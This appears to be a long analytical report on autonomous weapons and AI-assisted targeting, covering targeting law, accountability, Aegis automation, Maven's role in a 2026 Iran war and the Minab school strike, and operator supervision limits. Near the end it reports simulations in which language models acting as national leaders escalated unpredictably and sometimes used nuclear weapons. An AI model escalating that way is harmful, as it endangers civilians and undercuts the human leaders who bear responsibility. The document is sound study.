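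The munition works as well at noon as it did at dawn, but if 60 farm lorries and five army lorries now use the road each hour, there is about a 92% chance that the first lorry it finds is civilian. The ICRC warns of almost the same situation, in which a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over hits similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if the user should expect civilian vehicles to trigger it.

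A better camera might distinguish farm lorries from army ones, but it would not solve the problem of proportionality. Suppose the first lorry after noon belongs to the army, is full of ammunition, and is stuck in the middle of the crowd. The munition would correctly classify it as military, but the explosion might kill dozens of people.

Engineers could program the munition to hold fire whenever it detects more than, say, three people near the target. That rule would prevent this strike, and an army willing to miss some targets could make it stricter. But the rule would not account for the military value of destroying the lorry. A commander might accept some risk to bystanders to stop a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a hospital, but not to destroy a load of blankets. Telling these cases apart requires information about the rest of the battle.

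The risk also grows with the length of the flight. If there is a 1% chance in any given hour that civilians will start using the road, the chance over a nine-hour flight is about 9%. Over three days, with fresh munitions replacing spent ones, it is just over half. An assessment that is reasonable for the first hour may therefore be unreasonable for the whole period, even if nothing unusual has happened by the time Okoro makes it.

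### The case for deciding at launch

On one view, Okoro makes the lawful decision at 06:00, when he sets the area, the time limit and the target profile. The fullest official defence of this view is a United States working paper for the talks in Geneva, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), which argues that a commander can meet all three duties without knowing which particular target the weapon will hit. Likewise, an officer can lawfully lay anti-tank mines in a mountain pass without knowing which tank will set them off.

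On this account, the commander must intend to hit only military targets, have good reason to think the weapon will do so reliably, and judge that the risk to civilians is not excessive. Warnings, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms can reduce that risk further. The United States adds that a weapon that attacks only enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminating than a minefield or artillery fire, in which case using it might count as a precaution. This is a fair point if the army would otherwise have shelled the pass, but not if it would have sent a drone with a person watching the camera.

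*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends a similar position, arguing that the law mainly regulates how people use weapons. Its example is an autonomous anti-tank weapon in an area with heavy construction vehicles, which it might attack by mistake. Using the weapon there could still be lawful if destroying the tanks was critical, no more discriminating weapon was available, and the risk to civilians did not outweigh the military gain.

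The article also relies on a rule named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet forces were about to pursue him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg judged him on the information he had at the time and acquitted him of that charge, though it convicted him of others. Under this rule, a court should not convict Okoro merely because civilians died at noon.

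The rule is fair to soldiers but awkward to apply to a weapon that flies for nine hours. If only Okoro's knowledge at 06:00 counted, the less he learned afterwards, the better his defence would be. But the rule covers information that was reasonably available, so a court could also ask what he might have found out at 10:30.

The comparisons with artillery and mines support this view less than they seem to. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, so the facts have little time to change. Mines wait much longer, but governments found the general rules inadequate for them and wrote special ones. A Hague convention of 1907, for instance, requires unanchored contact mines at sea to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control. Designers could build the same limit into a drone, counting from the loss of control rather than from launch.

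### The case for deciding close to the strike

The opposing view is that people must keep assessing an attack, especially its proportionality, until shortly before the strike. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that earlier human input cannot replace control at the point of use, and that armies may need to run these weapons at human speed.

Sari gives the most precise legal argument for a continuing duty. The duty to verify a target concerns the actual person or object that the weapon is about to hit, which is still unknown at launch, so nobody can complete it then. An attacker must also verify what the target is before they can finish weighing civilian harm against its value. Sari divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the thing is legally a target, and picking out the individual object. At dawn Okoro could do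 the first three for lorries as a class, but by noon somebody needed to do them again.

This argument alone does not show that a person must finish judging whether an attack is lawful, because software might do part of that work. The ICRC rules that out, holding that only people can make the judgment. It concludes that the attack must begin at activation, because nobody intervenes after that. The user must therefore be satisfied at launch that every possible strike, anywhere in the area and at any time during the flight, would be lawful.

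The ICRC and the United States agree that a commander makes an important legal judgment at launch, but disagree about how much a commander can foresee. The ICRC thinks the judgment is possible only under strict limits, while the United States would leave more to the commander's assessment of risk. The United States also suggests that activating a weapon might not by itself be an "attack". This could weaken its case, because if the attack begins later, an assessment at launch may come too early to satisfy the rules on attacks.

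Lawyers have not settled when such an attack begins. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) consider two tests. Under the first, an attack begins when somebody first comes into direct danger, which might be when the weapon starts searching or only when it picks out a target. Under the second, it begins with the act that sets the attack in motion, by analogy with the 1996 rules on landmines, which apply from the moment somebody places the mine. A drone's attack would then begin at activation, except perhaps if its crew switched it on far from the area it will search.

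Some governments argue that because attackers have a duty to cancel an attack if it becomes unlawful, a person must supervise the weapon throughout. Others reply that this would outlaw ordinary missiles that nobody can recall after launch. That is a sound objection to requiring that every weapon be recallable, but such a missile typically flies for minutes, and its crew has usually chosen the target. If a weapon stays in the air all day, recalling it may be the only way to respond to information that arrives hours after launch.

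The duty to cancel an attack under Article 57 depends on what becomes "apparent", and if nobody watches the road, it may never become apparent that civilians are on it. An army should not be able to escape the duty by choosing not to look, and Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians. The ICRC therefore says that instructions issued before an attack are not enough. Where it is feasible to use a weapon that somebody can call off, the rules may require an army to choose it.

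If Okoro's headquarters heard about the fighting at 10:30 and the radio link worked, leaving the munition in the air would be very hard to defend. If the enemy had jammed the link since 07:00, nobody could have cancelled the attack, and a court would have to ask whether it was reasonable to launch a nine-hour weapon near a town without setting it to stop searching once it lost contact. An order can be lawful before anyone knows the exact target, as the launch-time view holds, but it should last only as long as the commander has good reason to rely on the facts behind it. On this road, that was probably two or three hours.

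### At sea, in a desert and in a town

At the 2020 Geneva talks, the chair reported that human judgment had to be reasonably close in time to an attack to remain valid. Boulanin and colleagues describe the prevailing assumption that the time between judgment and attack should be shorter when the surroundings are less predictable and civilians are more likely to be present. The table shows roughly what each view would permit.

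| Place | If judgment at launch is enough | If people must judge close to the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea | A search lasting many hours for a class of warship, away from shipping lanes | The same search, but a person looks at each ship before the weapon attacks it |
| Empty desert | A search for tanks lasting most of a day | The same search, with a person checking fresh pictures before each strike or, on a looser version, every few hours |
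| Town | A few minutes, against something unmistakable such as a rocket launcher that is firing, if the expected harm to neighbours is not excessive | A strike that a person has approved with a current view of the street |

Warships and submarines are easy cases for distinction because they are military by nature, and sensors can usually distinguish them from merchant ships. But even a warship can become an unlawful target, for example if its crew lowers the flag to surrender. A person watching would probably notice this, but a weapon that matches only a radar signature would not detect it. Small boats are much harder cases under either view, and it is disputed whether the law of war applies at all to people suspected only of smuggling.

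In a desert, both views allow a fairly long search because little changes from hour to hour. Some governments go further and presume that anything inside a defined area of heavy fighting is a legitimate target. That presumption is risky on any route refugees might take.

The two views differ least in a town. Article 51 forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target. An officer therefore could not declare a whole district one objective and send in a munition to find any soldiers there. Hardly anyone could predict at launch who would be standing next to a vehicle an hour later. Okoro's road resembled the desert at dawn and the town by noon, and the order he signed did not allow for the change.

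### Can anyone fairly take the blame?

Suppose the munition hits the farm lorry and kills the eleven people on board. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if a weapon is sufficiently autonomous, nobody can fairly be blamed for the deaths it causes. He reasoned that the programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target, and that they cannot control what a machine that learns from experience will choose. The commander did not choose the target, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less his orders determine what it does. The machine cannot be meaningfully punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death.

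He compared them to child soldiers, who are too independent for their officers to control fully but understand too little to bear full responsibility.

This argument is strongest against a weapon whose behaviour its users cannot predict. Okoro's munition is much simpler. It attacks six-wheeled lorries because he set it to, and if he should have foreseen civilian lorries, he is to blame for sending it. Schmitt and Thurnher similarly argue in *Out of the Loop* that a person decides to use the weapon, and that an officer who sends one that cannot recognise civilians into a place full of them is responsible for that decision. Sparrow's opponents can extend this reply to unpredictable weapons, because deploying one among civilians is itself reckless.

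People often call this reply "command responsibility", a doctrine with a narrower legal meaning. Under Article 86 of the protocol and Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, commanders can be liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. A munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, since the court tries only natural persons. The doctrine would apply to Okoro's colonel if she knew that he was launching munitions unlawfully and did nothing, while Okoro would be responsible for his own attack.

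Convicting him could be difficult. The protocol treats attacks on civilians as grave breaches only if the attacker acts "wilfully", which, according to the ICRC's commentary, includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who leaves the munition airborne after seeing the refugees may meet either test. One who launches it at dawn with a 9% risk that civilians will use the road probably does not meet the Rome Statute's test, even if a more careful officer would have set a shorter time limit. The gap in criminal law therefore mostly concerns carelessness, and governments could narrow it by making reckless or grossly negligent use of these weapons a military offence.

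A second gap appears when many people each contribute a little. Intelligence officers, programmers, testers and commanders may all act reasonably and still together produce a bad strike. Networked weapons make this worse because, as Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), different sensors and computers may find, check and attack the target on different occasions. Boulanin and colleagues report the response that modern armies already share decisions this way, and that this is acceptable if the chain of command makes clear who decides what and investigators can trace those decisions. Automatic logs would help if armies keep them and let investigators see them.

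A state can be responsible even if no individual is found guilty. Article 91 makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable for compensation where it has broken the rules. Okoro's government could therefore owe the families compensation even if no court convicted him. This answer is legally sound but weak in practice, because foreign victims can seldom force a government to pay. It also does not satisfy Sparrow, who was looking for an individual to blame.

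Human control does not guarantee accountability either. People made every decision in the Kabul strike of August 2021, and the Pentagon punished nobody. The system already accepts many explanations for officers' mistakes, and autonomy adds another.

### The argument from dignity

Some critics would object even if the munition never hit a civilian. They argue that killing someone because sensor readings match a profile treats that person as an object, since nobody has considered whether that particular person should die. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, helped bring this argument into the diplomatic debate in 2013. Human Rights Watch adds that machines cannot feel compassion. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* holds that moral responsibility requires a close connection between what the user intends and what happens in a specific attack.

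Opponents reply that a soldier who fires a shell over a hill doesn't consider anyone's individual life either, and that frightened or vengeful soldiers can treat people much worse than a machine would. Russia has argued that autonomous weapons could spare civilians by removing errors caused by an operator's mental state. If a weapon killed fewer civilians, many people at risk would presumably prefer it to one that better respected their dignity.

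The artillery comparison shows that lack of individual attention cannot be the whole objection, unless most modern warfare is equally undignified. The dignity argument is more persuasive against weapons that select people by their appearance or behaviour, because a person watching could recognise a gesture of surrender that the programmers never thought of. It barely applies to a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles, because they have nobody on board.

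## Which targeting decisions are too fast for a person?

Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that combat has become too fast for people, and this is true of some decisions. A missile flying at 850 metres a second that comes into view 20 kilometres from a ship will arrive in about 24 seconds (20,000 / 850 = 23.5). Many other targets are far slower. A smuggling boat 200 nautical miles from shore and travelling at 30 knots needs 6 hours 40 minutes to reach it (200 / 30 = 6.67), about a thousand times as long.

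The ship's crew has only part of the 24 seconds to decide. Suppose their interceptor flies as fast as the missile, so the two meet halfway. To destroy the missile at least five kilometres away, the crew must fire while it is ten kilometres off, about 12 seconds after it appears. If the radar takes four seconds to confirm that the missile is real and the launcher takes three to fire, five seconds remain for the decision. The crew would have time for a second shot only if they had fired the first the instant the missile appeared.

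An officer who spends 20 minutes checking the boat uses 5% of the time available. Meanwhile, the boat travels 10 of the 200 nautical miles to land.

The table shows the targeting cycle for both targets. It also includes a building, because American forces struck many fixed sites in their 2026 war with Iran.

| Step | Missile, 24 seconds away | Boat, 6 hours 40 minutes away | Building on a target list |
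|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Only a radar is quick enough | Software helps because the sea is large | Analysts may have found it years ago |
| Fix | Software compares its speed, height and course with a threat profile | An aircraft can go and look | Analysts can order new satellite pictures |
| Track | Software | Software, with a person checking now and then | It does not move |
| Target | The crew has to decide beforehand | An officer can consult a lawyer and a second analyst | Planners usually have days or weeks |
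| Engage | Software fires, or a person with five seconds to think | A person can give the order | A person can give the order |
| Assess | Software, because another missile may be close behind | A boarding party can search it | Analysts can take days, before the next strike on a similar site |

A navy has to automate the last four steps only against the missile. Some other targets allow more time, but only minutes. A rocket launcher may fire and drive away within five minutes, and a boat that attacks a warship from five nautical miles away at 30 knots arrives in ten minutes. A person can handle either if they are already watching and have the authority to fire, but probably not if they first have to get permission from a headquarters.

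### Deciding before the missile appears

Navies deal with the missile by making most of the decision in advance. American destroyers and cruisers use Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and weapons. The Phalanx gun is one of its components on the newest destroyers, according to *Aegis Modernization Program*, by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E).

The crew controls the automation through "doctrine statements", which are rules that set how Aegis responds to any object that meets certain conditions. One might cover any object approaching from the north, below 100 metres, faster than 300 metres a second and without a friendly identification signal. People enter these rules by hand. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ships' manuals, distinguishes manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation. Paul Scharre describes four modes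 in *Army of None* (2018).

| Mode | What Aegis does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays what the radar sees | Directs the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Works out how to hit the target | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the engagement | Must still act before the missile leaves |
| Auto-Special | Fires at whatever meets the doctrine statement | Can stop it, but does not have to approve it |

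Aegis is an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense only in Auto-Special mode. The ship's command decides whether to use automatic engagement. A Navy training slide, the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Posture 1*, permits automatic tracking and engagement "at command discretion". According to the slide, operators must take some action before any weapon can fire, even in this posture. Scharre adds that a key in the ship's combat centre can disable the weapons.

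The captain can therefore consider the rule carefully in advance, while the sailor on watch has only a few seconds to veto a particular shot. The veto is more useful if the sailor anticipates a problem, such as an airliner that will soon cross the area, and switches off the automatic mode beforehand.

This arrangement is reasonable because hardly anything civilian flies at 850 metres a second just above the waves. A drone boat that hunts speedboats among fishermen cannot rely on such a clear difference between its targets and civilian traffic.

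Automatic defences still sometimes fire at the wrong target. In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the cloud. A few rounds hit the Missouri. Patriot air-defence batteries have had deadlier accidents.

People make mistakes under the same pressure. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. This is a good argument for letting software do the tracking. But an automatic mode might still have shot the airliner down, depending on what the crew had written in the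 doctrine statement.

### Speed, numbers and jamming

People who say war is too fast for human decisions often mean one of three problems: a single target arrives very quickly, too many targets arrive together, or the enemy has cut the link between the weapon and its operator.

| Problem | What autonomy solves | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| Short reaction time | The weapon fires within the few seconds available | Earlier warning, decoys, jamming the missile's seeker, keeping ships further away |
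| Too many targets | The weapon handles them in parallel | More operators, software that ranks threats, approval of a whole group at once |
| A jammed link | The weapon carries on alone | A cable, a relay aircraft, a target chosen before the link fails, an order to return home |

When reaction times are short, earlier warning helps but extra staff do not, because ten officers cannot make a five-second decision any better than one. If an aircraft high above the ship spots the missile 200 kilometres away, the crew has nearly four minutes instead of 24 seconds.

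A large attack can leave little time to judge each target, even when the targets are slow. Suppose 60 propeller drones approach a base at 180 kilometres an hour and the radar detects them 30 kilometres away. They will arrive in ten minutes, which is plenty of time to judge any one of them. But one operator judging all 60 would have only ten seconds for each, while six operators dividing them up would have a minute for each. An officer could also approve the whole wave as a single group and let software decide which drone to shoot first.

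Jules Hurst, in a collection from the Modern War Institute at West Point, thinks machine learning is most useful when there is more data than the available staff can handle. He would let software that identifies objects run unsupervised only if a mistake would do little harm compared with the benefit, if the harm is reversible, or if an operator can limit the risk. Shooting at uncrewed drones over an empty field might pass this test, but shooting at crewed boats would not.

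Jamming can cut a drone off from its operator even when there is plenty of time to decide. A jammed drone might circle a parked lorry for an hour without the operator being able to approve an attack. Autonomy would let it attack anyway. Controlling the drone through a cable avoids jamming but limits its range, and a drone that flies home abandons the attack. Drone crews in Ukraine face this problem daily, and it is probably a stronger argument for autonomy in that war than speed is.

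An argument for autonomy in one situation often does not apply in another. The need to stop a missile within 24 seconds justifies an automatic gun on a destroyer, but it does not support using autonomous patrols against smugglers, who come slowly, in small numbers and with little ability to jam signals.

### Boyd's cycle

The most influential argument for speed in war comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist. He described fighting as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. If one side completes the cycle faster, its enemy keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. For example, a side that needs 10 minutes per cycle can act three times in half an hour, while a side that needs 15 minutes can act only twice. Over several rounds, the slower side may become so confused that it stops functioning.

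Applied to autonomous weapons, the argument is that a person in the loop slows the "decide" step and so gives the advantage to an enemy without one. A first-year midshipman made this argument in a 2017 opinion piece for the U.S. Naval Institute, and feared an attack like the one on USS Cole, an American destroyer that suicide bombers hit in Aden in 2000. The Cole is an awkward example because its crew saw the bombers' boat approaching and took it for a harmless harbour craft. Firing faster would not have helped them unless something had also identified the boat as hostile.

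Boyd stressed orientation, which means making sense of what one sees. If a force misunderstands the situation, acting quickly only leads it to make mistakes sooner.

In practice, most of the delay usually comes from collecting data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in March 2026 that before such software, analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes the remark, which is his estimate rather than a measurement. If it is roughly right, a target that takes ten hours to prepare involves nine hours 42 minutes of collection and 18 minutes of analysis. Halving the collection time would save almost five hours, while removing the human analyst would save 18 minutes.

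Approval takes time too. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* describes the six stages of the American air tasking cycle, which turns a commander's aims into daily orders for aircraft. The first four stages, all before the mission, are setting objectives, developing targets, matching weapons to them and writing the order. The paper also quotes a warning from a 1986 US Army manual that too much centralisation "slows action and leads to inertia". A general can speed up decisions without using a machine, by letting a captain make them.

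This reply weakens as software improves. If Maven cuts the collecting in the ten-hour example to 12 minutes, the whole job takes half an hour, and the same 18 minutes of thinking now account for 60% of it. The person is now the slowest part of the process, so a commander in a hurry will be tempted to shorten the review next.

### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that the company Palantir built from Project Maven. It combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and other data on one map, and marks possible targets. It also proposes aircraft or missiles to hit them and lets a user order the strike from the same screen. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Anthropic's language model, Claude,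 helped users generate and rank lists of targets.

| Period | Targets struck | Average interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 86 seconds | CSIS |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000, or about 340 a day | About four minutes | Klare, from a White House count |
| After three weeks | 300 to 500 a day | Three to five minutes | Al-Monitor, from a CSIS count |

The Pentagon and Palantir would not tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well Maven had performed. The intervals in the table don't show how long people spent reviewing each target, because many people can check targets in parallel and planners had prepared some of the list before the war.

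It is more useful to ask how much human attention each target received. CSIS cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people each worked 12 hours on 1,000 targets, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. With 2,000 people, it would get 24 hours. Cukor's estimate implies that only about 43 minutes of those 24 hours would be spent on analysis, but that is still three times the 14 minutes available with 20 people. Nobody has published how many people checked the targets in Iran, so these figures only illustrate what a staffing cut on that scale could do. They are a reason to doubt CSIS's view that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour.

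The Pentagon says that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on every strike, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Klare writes only that officers "supposedly" review each target. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that Maven also helps to move strikes through the chain of command for approval, so the same software may both produce a recommendation and speed up the check on it.

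Other checks had weakened before the war. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had cut the civilian-harm team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, from ten people to one. American targeting rules also make target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, optional. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it is unclear whether anyone used this process before the first strikes.

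### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. By June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base.

The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images show that it had separate entrances by early 2016, according to an analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, The Decoder reports. The military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026).

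In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Bloomberg later obtained a fuller account from people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises that account, Maven included the site among its recommended targets, some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much, and no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*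 (2026). That article's headline goes further than the findings it reports.

These accounts are largely compatible. People failed to update a record, the software passed the old record along, and other people had little time or inclination to question it. As in the 2021 Kabul strike, more time would have helped only if it had led to new evidence.

This target was not urgent, which is the most important point for the argument about tempo. The building had been standing there for years. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Surprise may require a force to hit a thousand sites on the same day, but people can check those sites in advance.

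One known disaster in 13,000 strikes does not establish an error rate, and journalists are more likely to discover a mistake that kills 123 children than one that destroys an empty warehouse. But the number of errors grows with the number of strikes, and a 1% error rate would mean about 130 wrong targets in the first 38 days. The only published accuracy figures are old. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software has changed a lot since then, and the error at Minab came from records rather than image recognition.

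After the strike, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes, The Yeshiva World reports. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, though it still cannot correct the official databases. This suggests that some of the time software saves could be used to check targets. If software saves analysts nine hours of collecting information, a commander can use that time for nine more targets or use one of the hours to check the first target.

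The last step of the targeting cycle also gives the military a chance to learn from its mistakes. Cohen found that by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence assessment that normally follows a strike of this kind, although a US official told him that a separate investigation had replaced it. By late November, the Pentagon had still not published the findings. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

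Speed did not bring victory either. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that he had mostly exhausted his list of targets, while Iran was still attacking American forces. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace of strikes with success. Boyd's argument applies less to a government that can absorb thousands of strikes and keep fighting than to an enemy who has to respond to each move.

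### Could machines start a war by accident?

Two automated forces might also fight each other too quickly for any leader to stop them. American writers have called combat at this pace "hyperwar", and Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", according to CNAS (2021). Each side might hand decisions to machines because it expects the other to do so, and both might then lose the ability to limit or end the fighting.

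CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a related fear of "flash wars". The name recalls the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down almost 1,000 points within minutes. Prices began to recover after a futures exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, but nobody has the power to impose such a pause on two hostile navies.

If two fleets each have a rule to return fire within five seconds, they could exchange 120 shots in the ten minutes it might take to wake a minister and explain what is happening. This could happen if the rule lets ships fire at launchers as well as incoming missiles, because every shot can then provoke another. If ships may shoot down only incoming missiles, the exchange ends when none are left.

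*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame in which RAND, an American research organisation, examined the problem. Players represented the United States and its allies on one side and China on the other, in an East Asian crisis at a time when autonomous weapons were widespread. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also gave their weapons more autonomy to signal resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. The researchers suggested that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, presumably because killing a crew is much graver than destroying a machine.

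More recent work has mostly tested language models in the role of national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) put five models in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of them. Neither study concerns fast weapons, since the models took turns and had as much time as they needed. The results are relevant to whether leaders should take advice from such models, but provide little evidence about how quickly two fleets might start shooting.

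Games like these are more useful for finding ways a crisis could go wrong than for estimating how likely those are. RAND's was a single game, so nobody can tell how often the same crisis would escalate with other players. Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than real ministers. In addition, the designers decide how the machines behave. In a separate RAND project, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to represent autonomous vehicles. That is a sensible way to explore tactics, but if the rules make machines quick to shoot, the game is not evidence that real machines will be.

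Another RAND study, for the US Air Force, found that individual technologies usually enable failures of deterrence rather than cause them, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies together aggravate older causes of war. If so, fast weapons would be most dangerous between states that already expect to be attacked. Those states would gain most from limiting automatic fire to incoming missiles and having a person decide whether to fire at the launcher, even though they might lose a ship while waiting for the decision.

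## How many machines can one person supervise?

Many proposed safeguards depend on somebody like Lind, the watchkeeper who can stop a drone boat's attack by pressing a button. He can prevent a mistaken attack only if he notices it, judges it correctly and acts in time. Suppose he notices 75% of mistaken attacks, judges 80% of those correctly, and has time to stop 90% of those. He would prevent 54% of the mistaken attacks (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.54), and the other 46% would go ahead even with a person on the loop.

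Those percentages are invented, but psychologists and engineers have studied all three abilities, mostly outside real weapons crews.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can operate "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it in 2003 as one way to measure how much attention robots demand. In its usual form, the formula is:

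**machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1**

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it, including working out what is happening. The formula adds one for the machine the operator is currently dealing with.

| Lind's job | Neglect time | Interaction time | Machines he could supervise |
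|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a drone boat's course every few minutes | 300 seconds | 30 seconds | 11 |
| Reviewing a proposed attack every few minutes | 300 seconds | 180 seconds | 2.7, so two in practice |
| Reviewing a proposed attack every eight hours | 28,800 seconds | 180 seconds | 161 |

Experiments have produced numbers close to those in the first row. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier findings that one person can command eight to 12 robots. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots on a search task, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight.

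Researchers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (2026) used it to decide how many inspection drones to give each participant in a study. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Relaunching a charged drone took the pilot about five seconds, switching to manual control took 38, and planning a new route took 51. Those timings imply a limit of nine to 12 drones.

These figures are for steering and searching. Deciding whether to kill people should take longer, and the second row of the table shows how sharply a longer review reduces the number of machines one person can supervise. A navy that advertises one operator for ten armed drones is therefore assuming either that proposed attacks will be rare or that the operator will hardly examine them.

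The third row uses the traffic from the earlier example, in which a drone boat flagged a vessel about every eight hours. However, Lind should not supervise 161 drone boats, partly because he doesn't know the true neglect time. A drone boat that has misclassified a ferry as a warship doesn't alert him to the error, so he may leave it alone for much longer than is safe.

### When the alerts arrive together

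The formula also assumes that machines need attention one after another. If Lind supervises the 11 machines in the first row, their demands add up to all of his time, but some will overlap. If the machines need him at random and he could deal with each immediately, even when their demands overlap, there is about a 35% chance at any moment that none needs him and a 26% chance that two or more do. He cannot use his idle time to handle demands that have not yet arisen, so a queue forms.

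Average workload can hide this problem. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots learning manual tasks, estimates that ten robots would occupy one operator 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It cautions that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". A robot arm can pause until somebody comes, which is often impossible in combat.

Suppose Lind supervises five drone boats, and each proposes one attack a day. If each review takes three minutes, he is busy for 15 minutes a day, or about 1% of the time. One night a group of speedboats enters the strait, and all five drone boats propose attacks within the same minute. Lind finishes his reviews after three, six, nine, 12 and 15 minutes. If each decision is useful only within ten minutes, the last two come too late.

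A second watchkeeper would solve this, but a manager who looked only at the average workload would think even Lind had far too little to do.

Alerts from weapons are especially likely to coincide because they often have a common cause. A flotilla, a storm or a burst of jamming affects every drone boat in the area at once. A faulty software update might also lead all five to flag the same fishing fleet. An operator therefore tends to have the least time for each decision when the machines are most likely to be wrong.

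### Long, quiet watches

Lind spends the other 99% of his time waiting, and people are bad at that too. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed signals towards the end of a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a similarly monotonous test. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in small steps, one each second, and participants had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. This happened 12 times every half hour for two hours.

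Participants missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Most of the decline came within the first hour, so shortening a shift from eight hours to four would not prevent it. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their performance.

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything seem to give up looking sooner.

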